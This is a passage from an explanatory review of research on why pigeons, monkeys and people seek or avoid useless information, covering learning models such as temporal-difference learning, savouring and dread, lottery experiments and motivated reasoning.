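Wyckoff's own explanation was that animals give too much weight to good news. The good-news cue becomes a conditioned reinforcer because food follows it. The bad-news cue should deter the animal equally, but if its effect is weaker, the animal prefers the informative option. According to Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, Wyckoff proposed that the value of a cue is in effect squared. If food is worth 10 and comes half the time, the informative cues score 100 or 0, which averages 50, while the uninformative cues score 5² = 25.

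Squaring values is not enough to explain the pigeons' choices. A signalled 20% chance of food scores 20, less than the 25 for an unsignalled 50% chance. A signalled 12.5% chance beats an unsignalled 50% chance only if values are raised to a power above 3. And no power explains why pigeons don't prefer certain food to a signalled 50% chance, since the certain option leads to an equally good cue twice as often.

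Giving every disappointment less weight in the learning rule doesn't explain the pigeons' choice either, because the learner then overvalues both options. If disappointments count a tenth as much as pleasant surprises, the signalled 20% chance settles at a value of 7.1 and the unsignalled 50% chance at 9.1, so the learner still chooses the 50% option. The pigeons must be neglecting specifically the disappointment that comes with the bad-news cue.

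Smith and colleagues propose roughly this and call it the stimulus value hypothesis. A pigeon compares the food-predicting cues that follow the two options and gives little weight to how often they appear. A temporal-difference learner would do the same if the good-news cue passed its value back to the choice and the bad-news cue did not. The informative option would then have a learned value of 10, whether it delivered food 50% of the time or 12.5%. The unsignalled 50% option would stay at 5, because the missing food would still lower the value of its cues. Certain food would also be worth 10, which explains the indifference.

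A bird like this is badly calibrated. It values the 12.5% option at 10 when the correct figure is 1.25. The error lasts for hundreds of trials, even though the bird sees every outcome on time, because it never uses its disappointments to correct the prediction.

A formula by the psychologist James Mazur leads to a similar neglect of bad news by a different route:

V = Σ Pᵢ / (1 + KDᵢ)

V is the value of a cue, Dᵢ is a possible delay before food, Pᵢ is the probability of that delay, and K sets how quickly value falls with delay. Only time spent with a cue that sometimes leads to food counts towards the delay, so time with the bad-news cue doesn't count, however often that cue appears. The good-news cue always comes 10 seconds before food, so with K at 1 its value is 1/11, or 0.091. An uninformative cue may have to appear once, twice or more before food comes, so the possible delays are 10,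 20, 30 seconds and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Weighting the value at each delay by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.064.

Ignoring the wait after bad news might make sense in the wild. A predator that can tell its prey will escape gives up the chase and does something else, so it loses little time. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a theory that laboratory animals value their options as if they could also leave, even though they have to wait.

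### Signals for good news

The *signals for good news* model, or SiGN, also emphasizes the good-news cue, but makes its effect depend on timing. It assumes that a cue becomes reinforcing when it shows that food is closer in time than it was a moment ago. A cue for food is more reinforcing if the food was uncertain. McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024) report in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* that the model, which has no adjustable parameters, fits 128 results from 33 publications on pigeons and starlings.

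They then tested a prediction they had made in advance, that the birds' preference would reverse if they had to spend longer making their choice. When a single peck is enough, the uninformative cues bring the bird hardly any closer to food than it already was, so they are much less reinforcing than the good-news cue. After a long choice phase, any cue that may lead to food means that food is now much closer. The uninformative cues then become reinforcing too, and they belong to the option that gives more food.

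In the first experiment, pigeons chose between a signalled 20% chance of food and an unsignalled 50% chance, with a 20-second wait after either. They took the signalled option 92% of the time when one peck settled the choice, but 20% of the time when the choice phase lasted about 30 seconds. In a second experiment, with an 8-second wait, they took the signalled option 96% of the time when the choice phase lasted about 2 seconds and 6% of the time when it lasted 35 seconds.

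Few theories of animal choice make a successful prediction of this kind. The stimulus value hypothesis gives no obvious reason for the reversal, since the cues signalled the same outcomes throughout. A temporal-difference learner with ordinary discounting gives no obvious reason either, because a longer choice phase lowers the value of both options by the same proportion. However, Smith and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that another model of choice besides SiGN implies that a longer choice phase weakens the preference. They also argue that SiGN's account of the good-news cue doesn't explain why pigeons are indifferent between a signalled 50% chance of food and certain food.

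### Whether uncertainty is unpleasant

Daniel Berlyne, a pioneer of research on curiosity, proposed in 1957 that animals value information because it reduces uncertainty. He suggested measuring uncertainty in bits, the unit of Claude Shannon's information theory. Learning the outcome of a 50% chance yields 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits for a 20% chance and 0.54 bits for a 12.5% chance. On this theory, bad news should be as welcome as good news, because it settles the question equally well.

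Pigeons don't behave this way. In several experiments, responding could produce a bad-news cue in bad periods but had no effect in good ones. Ajuwon and colleagues report that the bad-news cue alone did not keep pigeons responding, and that the theory fell out of favour as a result. It is less clear how the odds of food affect pigeons' preference for signals. One study found that they wanted signals most when food was unlikely, although there was then less uncertainty to remove. Another found that their preference increased with uncertainty.

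The pigeons' choice to turn down a certain three pellets is also hard to explain if uncertainty is simply unpleasant, because the certain option had none. It would make more sense if information were pleasant in itself, since a bird could then accept some uncertainty for the pleasure of resolving it. Suppose a portion of food is worth 10 and the learner gets a fixed reward for each bit of information. A signalled 12.5% chance of food then beats an unsignalled 50% chance only if the 0.54 bits it provides are worth more than 3.75, which is about 7 per bit, or more than two thirds of a portion. With a reward that large, a bird should also prefer a signalled 50% chance to certain food. The birds in the table leaned that way, although those in the earlier study were indifferent. A large enough reward for information could therefore fit many of the choices, but it would not explain the refusal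 to work for bad news.

An experiment with rats gives Berlyne more support. Ajuwon and colleagues trained 24 rats on two options that each gave food half the time, after a 10-second wait. For one group, the informative option produced one sound before food and another before no food. A second group heard a sound only when food was coming, and a third heard one only when it was not. If a preference for the informative option depended on an explicit cue for good news, the third group should not have developed it. The third group took longer to develop the preference, but by the end the three groups chose the informative option 99.8%, 98.8% and 90% of the time.

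But silence after pressing the informative lever was itself good news for the third group, and the rats seem to have understood this. They spent 1.76 seconds with their heads in the food tray during a silence that came before food, compared with 0.70 seconds during the sound that meant no food. The silence could therefore have become a conditioned reinforcer. Animals generally find it harder to learn from the absence of a signal than from its presence, which would explain the slow start. Ajuwon and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out, though they think reducing uncertainty probably plays some part.

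The best evidence that bad news matters to pigeons is in *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (González and Blaisdell, 2023). González and Blaisdell first trained eight pigeons to prefer an option with a signalled 20% chance of food to one with an unsignalled 50% chance. They then gave food after half of the cues that had meant no food. This raised the signalled option's overall chance of food to 60%, but the pigeons chose it less. In a separate phase, they stopped giving food after the more common of the unsignalled option's two cues. The pigeons chose that option more, even though its overall chance of food had fallen from 50% to 10%. After two weeks' rest, their original preference returned.

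Both shifts are in the direction that Berlyne's theory predicts. Feeding the birds after the bad-news cue reduced the information from the signalled option from 0.72 bits to 0.17. Withholding food after the other option's common cue raised the information from that option from 0 to 0.27 bits. A learner that ignores only cues that rule out food would show the first shift but not the second. It would start counting the former bad-news cue, which would lower the signalled option's learned value from 10 to 6. The tests included only 20 unrewarded choices after each change, so the result needs repeating before it can outweigh the older evidence that pigeons ignore bad news.

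Monkeys value information more when they are more uncertain, which fits Berlyne's theory better than Wyckoff's. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov think both mechanisms operate, in proportions that vary with the species, the individual and the situation, and people seem to vary in the same way. This is probably right, although a theory that can adjust the balance between two mechanisms is harder to refute.

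### A lapse of attention

*Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’* (Beierholm and Dayan, 2010) explains the monkeys' behavior without giving any value to information or any special weight to good news. It uses an ordinary temporal-difference learner, except that this one has to keep its place in the task in working memory during the wait. The learner sometimes loses its place, and does so more often when the predicted reward is low.

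Suppose that a lapse makes the learner treat the situation as worth nothing until the reward comes. The good-news cue is exciting, so lapses are rare, say 2% of the time, and the cue's value falls only from 10 to 9.8. Lapses are common after the bad-news cue, but they don't change its value, which is already zero. After an uninformative cue, lapses happen 10% of the time and lower its value from 5 to 4.5. The informative option is then worth 4.9, the average of 9.8 and 0, so the learner prefers it by 0.4.

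The same difference accounts for the dopamine recordings. A third of the trials offered only the informative colour, a third offered only the other, and a third offered both. If we assume the monkeys always chose the informative colour when they could, the learner's prediction before a target appears is about 4.77. The informative colour then produces an error of +0.13, and the other colour produces an error of −0.27. Beierholm and Dayan's simulations also reproduced the monkeys' preference for early news and their slow change of preference when the colours swapped meanings. Learning and reversal took the monkeys 1,200 to 2,400 choices, which Beierholm and Dayan take to suggest that the monkeys placed very little value on information itself.

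Lapses can't explain much of what the birds do. To prefer a signalled 20% chance of food to an unsignalled 50% chance, the learner would have to lose track on more than 60% of the unsignalled trials. To prefer a signalled 12.5% chance, it would have to lose track on more than 75%. Beierholm and Dayan acknowledge that lapses similarly fail to explain why pigeons chose a signalled 50% chance over certain food. For the monkeys, they suggest checking whether dopamine bursts after uninformative cues fall into two groups across many trials. If a monkey has lost track, a large drink is a complete surprise, so the burst should be about twice as high as when it was paying attention. They warn that dopamine neurons fire so slowly that the two groups would be hard to tell apart.

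Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka would instead add a reward for information to the temporal-difference learner, because such a learner needs informative cues to learn quickly. They point out that standard models do not act to obtain these cues, and that TD(λ), a popular version that can pass an error back over many steps at once, avoids them. But the monkeys kept choosing information long after they had learned what every cue meant, when it could no longer help them learn the task. The reward would therefore have to stay fixed even when the information doesn't help, perhaps because information is usually useful in nature. To fit the pigeons' choices, the learner would also have to get the reward only for good news, and the reward would have to matter less as the choice phase grew longer.

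## How people seek, pay for and refuse news

Experiments with people can reveal more than experiments with pigeons, because people can say how curious they are and can pay to stay ignorant. Most of these experiments again offer only non-instrumental information, about lotteries whose results the players can't change.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2018), in *Valuation of knowledge and ignorance in mesolimbic reward circuitry*, let 62 people choose whether to see the results of a series of lotteries. The design matches the one in Cognitive Atlas' *Non-instrumental information seeking task* (2018). In some rounds the player wins $1 or nothing, and in others loses $1 or nothing. A pie chart shows the odds, from 10% to 90%. The player picks one of two offers, which differ in how likely they are to reveal the result. A coloured cue then shows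 whether the result or only a row of Xs will appear. Every result counts towards the final payment whether or not the player sees it, so looking can't change what the player earns.

People chose to learn the outcome more often when they stood to win than when they stood to lose. Their interest rose with the chance of a gain and fell with the chance of a loss. They were also willing to pay to find out when the news was likely to be good, and to avoid finding out when it was likely to be bad. Indifference could explain why people turn down free information, but people who pay to avoid it must expect to be worse off knowing.

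Charpentier and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 of the players. A cue that the result is about to appear produces no ordinary prediction error for money. Yet activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, resembled a response to reward when the lottery was promising, but not when it was likely to go badly. This activity was separate from the response to winning or losing, and it predicted people's preferences for information. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the prospect of knowing for both kinds of lottery.

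According to Neuroscience News' *How Your Brain Decides Between Knowledge and Ignorance*, the researchers think their findings may help explain why people check their bank accounts less when they suspect the balance has fallen, and why some avoid medical screening. The findings fit the bank account example better, because a screening result can save a patient's life and refusing it gives up far more than the players did. A dislike of bad news that is worth a few cents in a lottery might not be enough to explain that refusal.

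### Four lotteries with the same value

A learner that only weighted good and bad news unequally would not behave like these players. If falls in value count half as much as rises, then by the earlier arithmetic, hearing the result of a $1 lottery is worth 8 cents at either a 20% or an 80% chance of winning. The two are equal because the effect depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, and this is 0.16 in both cases. Hearing the result is also worth 8 cents if the player has a 20% or an 80% chance of *losing* the dollar, since escaping a loss raises the expected total just as a win does. If falls counted double, the player would pay 16 cents to avoid hearing each of the four results.

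Berlyne's uncertainty theory has the same symmetry, because each of the four results provides 0.72 bits.

Both rules get the effect of uncertainty partly right. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021) note that information-seeking in the Charpentier experiment was strongest when the odds were most uncertain, for gains and losses alike. Interest therefore peaks at middling odds, as p(1 − p) does, but it is higher for likely gains than for unlikely ones, and lower for likely losses than for unlikely ones. People who want news more when a win is likely must be responding to the belief they will probably end up with, as well as to how much the news will change their belief.

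van Lieshout and colleagues tested whether the hump and the tilt are separate. Their participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with an amount of money attached to each colour. The computer drew one marble, and the player won or lost that amount. In three experiments with 100 people in all, players rated their curiosity from 1 to 4, and then saw the result half the time whatever rating they had given. In a fourth, 34 people could see the result only if they waited an extra 3 to 6 seconds, which they agreed to do in 45% of the rounds.

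Curiosity was higher for gains than for losses, and it rose with uncertainty by about the same amount in both. Van Lieshout and colleagues therefore conclude that people have two independent drives, one to reduce uncertainty and one to hear good things. The rating experiments also make it less likely that people seemed more curious about gains only because they say yes more readily when money is on offer, since a high rating didn't get anyone the answer.

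Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, also found that uncertainty and the prospect of good news mattered when people had to exert effort for useless information. The preference for pleasant information appears even with trivia. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, let people wait 10 to 30 seconds for the answers to questions such as which poisonous snake smells like cut cucumbers. Among questions that made people equally curious, the odds of waiting were 1.31 times as high for those that other people had rated as positive as for neutral ones. People were no less likely to wait for answers to negative questions than to neutral ones.

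### How good news can make a wait more pleasant

In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) explain the wish for early news through anticipatory utility, the pleasure of waiting for a reward. They propose that the prediction error from good news boosts this pleasure. They got the idea from pigeons, some of which pecked excitedly after learning that an uncertain meal was coming and kept pecking until it arrived, while birds that had been sure of food all along waited quietly.

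In their model, a cue appears at time 0 and a reward R arrives after a wait of T seconds. The pleasure of looking forward to it grows as it gets closer:

savouring at time t = R e^(−ν(T − t))

A small ν (nu) means that the pleasure builds slowly over the whole wait, and a large one means that it comes in a rush at the end. If the learner discounts the future at a rate g per second, the savouring over the whole wait adds up to

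S = R (e^(−gT) − e^(−νT)) / (ν − g)

The value of the cue is this total, multiplied by a weight, plus the discounted reward itself:

value of cue = (η₀ + c|δ|) S + R e^(−gT)

The weight has a fixed part, η₀ (eta), and a part that grows with the size of the prediction error δ when the cue appears. Without the second part, the model predicts no preference for early news. At even odds, an informative cue brings full savouring half the time, which averages out to the same amount as the half savouring an uninformative cue brings every time. The second part adds savouring only to informative cues, because uninformative ones produce no prediction error.

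Suppose someone has an even chance of a prize worth 10. Good news then produces an error of 5. With η₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.02, this error doubles the weight from 0.1 to 0.2. The table uses the rates Iigaya and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, 0.082 per second for ν and 0.041 for g. It assumes that not getting the prize is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

| Wait | Average savouring, told at once | Average savouring, not told | Advantage of early news |
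|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7.5 seconds | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40 seconds | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Early news becomes more attractive as the wait grows, until discounting takes over.

To test this, Iigaya and colleagues had 14 heterosexual men choose whether to find out at once if they would get a reward or to wait without knowing. The reward was an erotic picture rather than money, because people can enjoy a picture as soon as it appears but have to leave the laboratory to spend money. The men had no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but they preferred to find out at once when it was 20 or 40. In a second experiment, 31 people saw how long the wait would be, which varied at random, before choosing between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". They too showed no preference when the wait was 10 seconds or less, but clearly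 preferred to find out when it was 20 or 40.

To fit the choices at short waits, the model also had to include dread. The men's choices suggested that they found getting no picture about as unpleasant as they found a picture pleasant. In the model, a cue that no picture was coming therefore caused dread, and the cue's prediction error amplified it. The model has to use the size of the error and ignore its sign, because a negative error would otherwise turn dread into pleasure. Dread built up mostly in the last few seconds of the wait, so it offset the savouring in short waits but not in long ones.

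The model predicts that the preference for early news eventually fades as the wait grows, but this remains untested. Iigaya and colleagues calculate that detecting it with 30 people would require waits of more than 135 seconds. They also never asked people to give up any reward for the news, although the model implies that people would do so.

The model explains the tilt towards likely gains less well. Suppose the boost comes from the ordinary prediction error. Good news arrives with chance p and brings an error of (1 − p)R, so its average boost is proportional to p(1 − p), which is again the same at 20% and 80%. Iigaya and colleagues also count the boosted savouring as part of the error. In the simple case without dread, this makes an unlikely win more attractive to hear about than a likely one, because the good news is more surprising. That prediction matches the behaviour of the pigeons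 that chose a signalled 20% chance of food, but not that of the players in Charpentier's lotteries.

### Savouring in the scanner

*The value of what's to come* (Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) repeated the picture task with 39 people in a brain scanner, varying the odds from 5% to 95% and the wait from 1 to 40 seconds. People again wanted early news more when the wait was longer. The odds affected different people in different ways, so they had no consistent effect across the group.

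The researchers fitted the model to each person's choices, calculated how savouring should rise and fall during each wait, and looked for brain regions whose activity followed the same course. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, followed the model's savouring but not the ordinary expected value of the picture. When a cue appeared, activity in the dopamine regions of the midbrain followed the prediction error, and an error that included savouring matched this activity better than one based on the picture alone.

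A dopamine burst is brief, but in the model, the boost must last for the whole wait. The hippocampus, which is involved in memory and imagining the future, may sustain it. Its response to the cue varied with the size of the surprise, and it stayed more active during the wait after good news than after an uninformative cue. The correlation between its activity and that of the other two regions also varied as the model predicted.

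The brain activity is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that savouring makes people choose early news. The midbrain and hippocampus results came from searches limited to those regions, and no region showed a reliable signal for dread. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, showed no significant response to the prediction error. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the long gaps between cue and reward may explain this. In the Charpentier study, the region did respond to promising offers of information. Iigaya and colleagues also leave open whether the wait feels pleasant.

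Scalp recordings also haven't settled whether information is rewarding in itself, as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka proposed, or whether prediction errors boost savouring and dread. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* found a response to getting more or less information than expected, but both theories predict that the same events would trigger this response.

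### When the news can only be bad

If dread works like savouring, people should avoid early news of unpleasant outcomes. In *Do you want to know a secret?*, Embrey, Liew and colleagues (2020) tested this with waits of up to 80 seconds. In one experiment, 49 people who had fasted for two hours had an even chance of getting an M&M. In another, 51 people had an even chance of hearing ten seconds of microphone feedback, which listeners in an earlier study had ranked the second most unpleasant of 34 sounds. The table shows how often participants in each experiment chose to find out immediately.

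| Possible outcome | 1 second | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or nothing | 45% | 43% | 70% | 72% |
| Unpleasant sound or silence | 52% | 51% | 73% | 74% |

People wanted early news of the sound at least as much as early news of the chocolate. When 40 students played for points, worth about 10 Australian cents a round, they chose to find out 63% of the time on average. Neither the length of the wait nor the difference between winning and losing affected how often they chose to. Students who wanted to know about wins also tended to want to know about losses.

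Embrey and colleagues conclude that people mainly dislike uncertainty, and that a longer wait means more of it. *Comparing Anticipation and Uncertainty-Penalty Accounts of Noninstrumental Information Seeking* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from three experiments. In *Invariant information preferences across reward valence and magnitude*, Liew and Newell also found that preferences for information did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. Liew and Newell both worked on the Embrey study, so their finding is not quite independent support.

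The conflict with Charpentier and colleagues may arise partly because declining the news had different consequences in the two sets of experiments. In the Embrey experiments, people who chose not to know still heard the awful noise when the wait ended, so they could only postpone the bad news. In the dollar lotteries, players who declined never saw the result of that round. Loss aversion gives people a reason to refuse bad news altogether, but in Kőszegi and Rabin's model it gives them no reason to delay news they will get anyway.

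This difference can't explain all the results. Embrey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a picture always appeared after 20 seconds. People wanted early news when the picture might be erotic, but were indifferent when it might show a mutilated body. That experiment gave each person only nine choices, and the results varied widely between people. Results also varied in the Embrey experiments, where most people wanted news more as the wait grew, but a few chose more often not to know.

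*Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, published in January 2026, argues that dread is usually stronger than savouring. If losses count double, people dread losing $100 as much as they savour gaining $200. Dread is also purely unpleasant, while savouring is mixed with impatience, as when people wait for a holiday. The paper adds that laboratory studies tend to find plenty of dread and little savouring, and that most people want to settle a lottery sooner when the prize is larger. If that is right, some of the desire for early news that is attributed to savouring in the Iigaya model may be impatience. But strong dread makes it harder to explain why so many people asked whether the noise was coming.

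Curiosity can evidently outweigh considerable discomfort. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted physical pain to learn the result of a lottery early, even though they couldn't use the information. They wanted it more when the lottery paid more on average and when its possible results were further apart, so both the tilt and the hump appear here too. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*, reports on a brain-imaging study in which people tried to find out what they would have got from a different choice, even though knowing could make them feel regret.

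### Which prize people choose to look at

People usually face several unknowns and can't look into all of them. Another experiment, which van Lieshout and colleagues cite as evidence that people have several motives for curiosity, used such a choice to separate interest in a particular prize from the wish to know the total. In each round, players saw two lotteries and received the sum of one prize from each, but they could look at only one of the prizes. One lottery had a wider range of possible prizes than the other and accounted for at least 80% of the variance in the total. A player who wanted to reduce uncertainty about the total should therefore have looked at that lottery's prize, whichever lottery paid more on average.

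Of the 257 people who played for gains, 17% did roughly this and ignored the averages. About half were drawn both to the wide lottery and to the one with the higher average, and another 18% responded only to the average. When 140 people played to avoid losses, they tended to look at the lottery with the smaller average loss, but this tendency was weaker, and 17% preferred to look at the one with the larger average loss.

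Unequal weights can't explain an interest in the richer lottery, because adding 100 points to every prize raises the average but leaves every rise and fall the same size. The Iigaya model can't explain it either, because it calculates savouring from the total reward. The experimenters suggest that people savour each prize separately, and that savouring grows faster than the chance of getting the prize.

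Such a curve can also produce the tilt. Suppose that expecting a certain dollar gives 10 units of pleasure, and that the pleasure of expecting a possible dollar is proportional to the cube of the chance of getting it. At a 20% chance, finding out brings an average of 2 units and not finding out brings 0.08, so the news is worth about 1.9. At 80%, the averages are 8 and 5.12, so the news is worth about 2.9, and at even odds it is worth about 3.8. These figures reproduce the hump and the tilt for gains. For losses, though, the same curve predicts that people will be most eager to avoid news near even odds, which is where the players in the Charpentier and van Lieshout experiments were most curious, so a separate dislike of uncertainty still seems necessary to explain the results.

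The players paid little for information. In a further task, 90 of them chose between a lottery that revealed its prize at once and one that didn't, and this time their choice affected their earnings. The typical player gave up about 27 points of average winnings, or roughly 5 cents, for the information. Pigeons have given up three quarters of their food. The two sacrifices are hard to compare because 5 cents means little to anyone, but the result does show that even a weak motive can produce a consistent preference when looking is free.

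### What differs between people

Some of the players who chose which of two prizes to look at also filled in questionnaires about anxiety, depression, curiosity and risk-taking. None of the scores predicted whether a player looking at gains would favour the wide lottery or the rich one, so the large differences between players remained unexplained.

Two experiments published in 2025 study these differences by measuring what people will pay. *To Each Their Own* (2025) asked workers whether they wanted to learn how well other people had done on a task. They answered separately for each level of performance they might have reached themselves, such as 6 to 10 rows below average. At each level, they could spend up to 50 cents of a bonus to get the information or to avoid it. The same person could therefore pay to get flattering news and pay to avoid unflattering news. The workers made these choices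 both for information they would receive before a second round of the task, when it might affect how hard they worked, and for information they would receive afterward, when it no longer could.

*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025) studies how a person's usual level of anxiety relates to what they will pay for non-instrumental information. It models the choice in terms of planning with limited mental resources, whereas one influential view is that anxious people can't tolerate uncertainty. News can help with planning even when the outcome is fixed, because a patient who knows a test result has one future to plan for instead of two. That would be a reason to want bad news as much as good, and possibly to want it more when a long wait leaves more time for planning, but it would not be a reason to pay to avoid news.

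## How a learner can bend its own predictions, and what stops it

Turning away bad news only stops a prediction from falling, so a learner that could raise its predictions at will would gain more. Someone who could decide to believe in a prize would get the same signal the woman got when she opened the letter, and could get it again each morning if the belief lapsed overnight.

People bend their own predictions much less than they might. *Valence & Beliefs*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, points out that nobody spends all day opening an empty wallet, each time expecting to find it full of cash. Byrnes's explanation is that different things train different parts of the brain. The world model predicts what the senses are about to register, and each mistake moves later predictions towards what they actually registered. Reward trains the parts that make decisions,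 not the world model, so someone who opens an empty wallet comes to believe it is empty, however much they want the cash. DreamerV3, the artificial agent with two separate learning loops, has the same division.

### Why people see lions

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, describes what could go wrong without this division. A man sees a lion, panics and runs away, and his day is ruined. This is worse than he expected, so if reward trained his visual system, he would become slightly less likely to recognise the next lion, and eventually one would eat him.

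In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander published objections from several readers that being eaten is much worse than a ruined day, so a system that learned from reward would learn to see lions very well. Whether they are right depends on how the learner assigns credit. Suppose a peaceful walk is worth 10, a walk spent running from a lion is worth 8, and a mauling is worth 0. One walk in a hundred has a lion on it. If the man never recognises lions, every walk looks the same to him, so he predicts the average value of 9.9. Recognising a lion would then produce an error of 8 − 9.9 = −1.9. Failing to recognise it produces no error until the lion attacks, when the error is −9.9.

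A learner that adds up all later errors does better by seeing the lion. But the simple actor from the first section credits each step only for the error that immediately follows, so it would learn not to see the lion. The critic can't correct this, because an unrecognised lion looks the same as empty grass. The loss therefore lowers the critic's prediction only slightly, for every walk.

Alexander replied by imagining that he owns Bitcoin he won't sell until he retires, and that he checks the price every day. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. Nothing would ever punish him for misreading the arrow, especially if he died before retiring. Yet he doesn't start seeing green arrows on bad days. Alexander concedes that reward might still shape vision in some general way, so that nothing could flip the arrow without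 damaging the rest of his sight. But the example shows that later punishment isn't what keeps his vision accurate.

Turning to look at a possible lion is harder to classify, because the action gathers evidence. In the same comments, Byrnes suggests that visual attention is trained by a different reward signal, which treats scary or exciting things as good. Noticing a lion would then be rewarding for that part of the brain, even though it is bad news for the man. This signal would resemble the separate dopamine signals, described earlier, that teach fear.

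### Choosing what to look at

The separate training has a loophole because the learner's decisions affect what its world model learns from. In Byrnes's example, a man wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't make himself believe it without evidence, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the first 50 and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model then learns from the stories in the ordinary way, and he comes to believe it sincerely.

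A calibrated learner would take the search into account. Any large group includes enough violent people for 50 stories, so finding them is almost no evidence of how common they are. The trick works only if the man treats the stories as if he had come across them by chance.

Researchers disagree about whether wishes can also change what people see when they look straight at something. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, argue that wishes affect only where people look and how they respond. In one experiment they challenge, 30 people saw pictures that blended a face with a scene, and judged which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on the face or the scene, and the player won or lost the same amount. The true mixture settled the bet, and each correct answer earned the player 10 cents. Players therefore gained nothing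 by favouring the answer they hoped for, but they still leaned towards it. When an opponent made the bet, they leaned the other way, so they weren't just repeating a word they had read. The more biased players earned less. In the half of the group with the stronger bias, activity in visual areas of the brain also shifted towards the picture they wanted.

In one of their own experiments, Wolf and colleagues had 20 people follow two moving dots with their eyes and say which was faster. A correct answer paid ten times as much for one dot as for the other. People's answers shifted towards the better-paid dot, but their eye movements, which usually match perceived speed closely, did not. This shows that people can give a biased answer without seeing things differently. Unlike the players in the betting experiment, however, people who were unsure had good reason to name the better-paid dot, because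 the payment depended on their answer.

Wolf and colleagues' results on where people look are a stronger challenge. They showed people blends of faces and houses, along with drawings such as the one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People's eyes began to move to a different part of the picture about a third of a second before they reported that what they saw had changed. In another test, 24 people stared at a fixed point. The picture looked evenly balanced at 43% face when the point was between the face's eyes, and at 49% face when it was on part of the house. A player who hopes for a face and looks where its eyes would be may therefore really see more of a face, which would be an example of Byrnes's loophole within a single glance.

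*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports a result that fits the loophole less well. When people could choose what to examine, they spent more time on the option they had already picked, and this made them less likely to change their minds. But when the experimenters made them look at that option for longer, their later choices didn't shift in the same way. If the extra data alone were responsible, the effect should have been the same whether the participants or the experimenters chose the data.

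### Choosing what to think about

Byrnes extends the argument from looking to thinking. He uses *valence* to mean the brain's running judgement of how good a thought is, which is close to the critic's predicted value. People tend to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. The valence of a complex thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

Someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how keeps the thought "and then the coconut is open" in mind while searching for steps that could lead there. The pleasant ending makes every step of the search more appealing, so they carry on. An engineer who wonders how a new design might fail has to keep a picture of the failure in mind. Failure would be embarrassing and mean more work, so the engineer soon finds an excuse to stop looking. The engineer may correctly judge every flaw that comes to mind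 and still be too confident, because few flaws come to mind. This is why some organisations give the job of finding flaws to a separate team that wants the design to fail.

By Byrnes's rule, people should drop horrible thoughts, but anxious people seem to dwell on them. For example, a parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample. The rule would still hold if the parent secretly wanted the child to be in danger, perhaps to win an argument about the curfew, but Byrnes thinks this is rarely true.

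Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. A person with a very itchy arm can drop one unpleasant thought about the itch, but the next thought will probably be about the itch too. He thinks the physical feeling of anxiety holds attention in the same way, so the parent keeps thinking of frightening explanations without finding any of them attractive.

The theory explains hopeful thinking with one mechanism and fearful thinking with another, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of it. But researchers can test the second mechanism, because it implies that anxiety should make people less able to ignore bad news.

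### Deciding when to stop

Someone can also look at the right evidence but stop as soon as it is favourable. Suppose half the patients with some symptom are ill, and doctors are right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. A man with the symptom goes home if the first doctor says he is well. Otherwise, he asks a second doctor and believes whatever that doctor says. He will end up believing he is well 66% of the time, although his chance of being well is 50%.

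The man becomes too hopeful only because he forgets the first doctor's opinion when he prefers the second. Stopping early would not cause this error by itself. If he combined the two opinions correctly, he would put his chance of being well at 80% after good news from the first doctor, 50% if the doctors disagreed and 6% if both gave him bad news. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 50%.

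Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, note that a patient diagnosed with a serious illness may also ask for a second opinion because such illnesses are rare, which is sensible. To remove this complication, they designed a game. Their 84 players watched telephones and televisions go by on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory. Each factory sometimes made the other product. Players had "invested" in one type of factory, and they gained points when they were in that type and lost points when they were in the other, whatever they answered. They also earned points for answering correctly.

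The players watched fewer items before concluding that they were in the factory they wanted, and they accepted weaker evidence for it. They mistook 31% of the unwanted factories for wanted ones, and 25% of the wanted factories for unwanted ones. A second group of 92 people behaved the same way. In the model that fitted best, players started slightly closer to the answer they wanted and gave more weight to evidence for it. The effect of the starting point shrinks as evidence comes in, while the effect of the weighting can grow.

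Wolf and colleagues caution that, in models of this kind, becoming steadily more inclined to give one answer while waiting would look the same as giving more weight to the evidence for it. The game clearly shows that wishes affect when people stop and what they answer, but it is weaker evidence that wishes affect what they believe.

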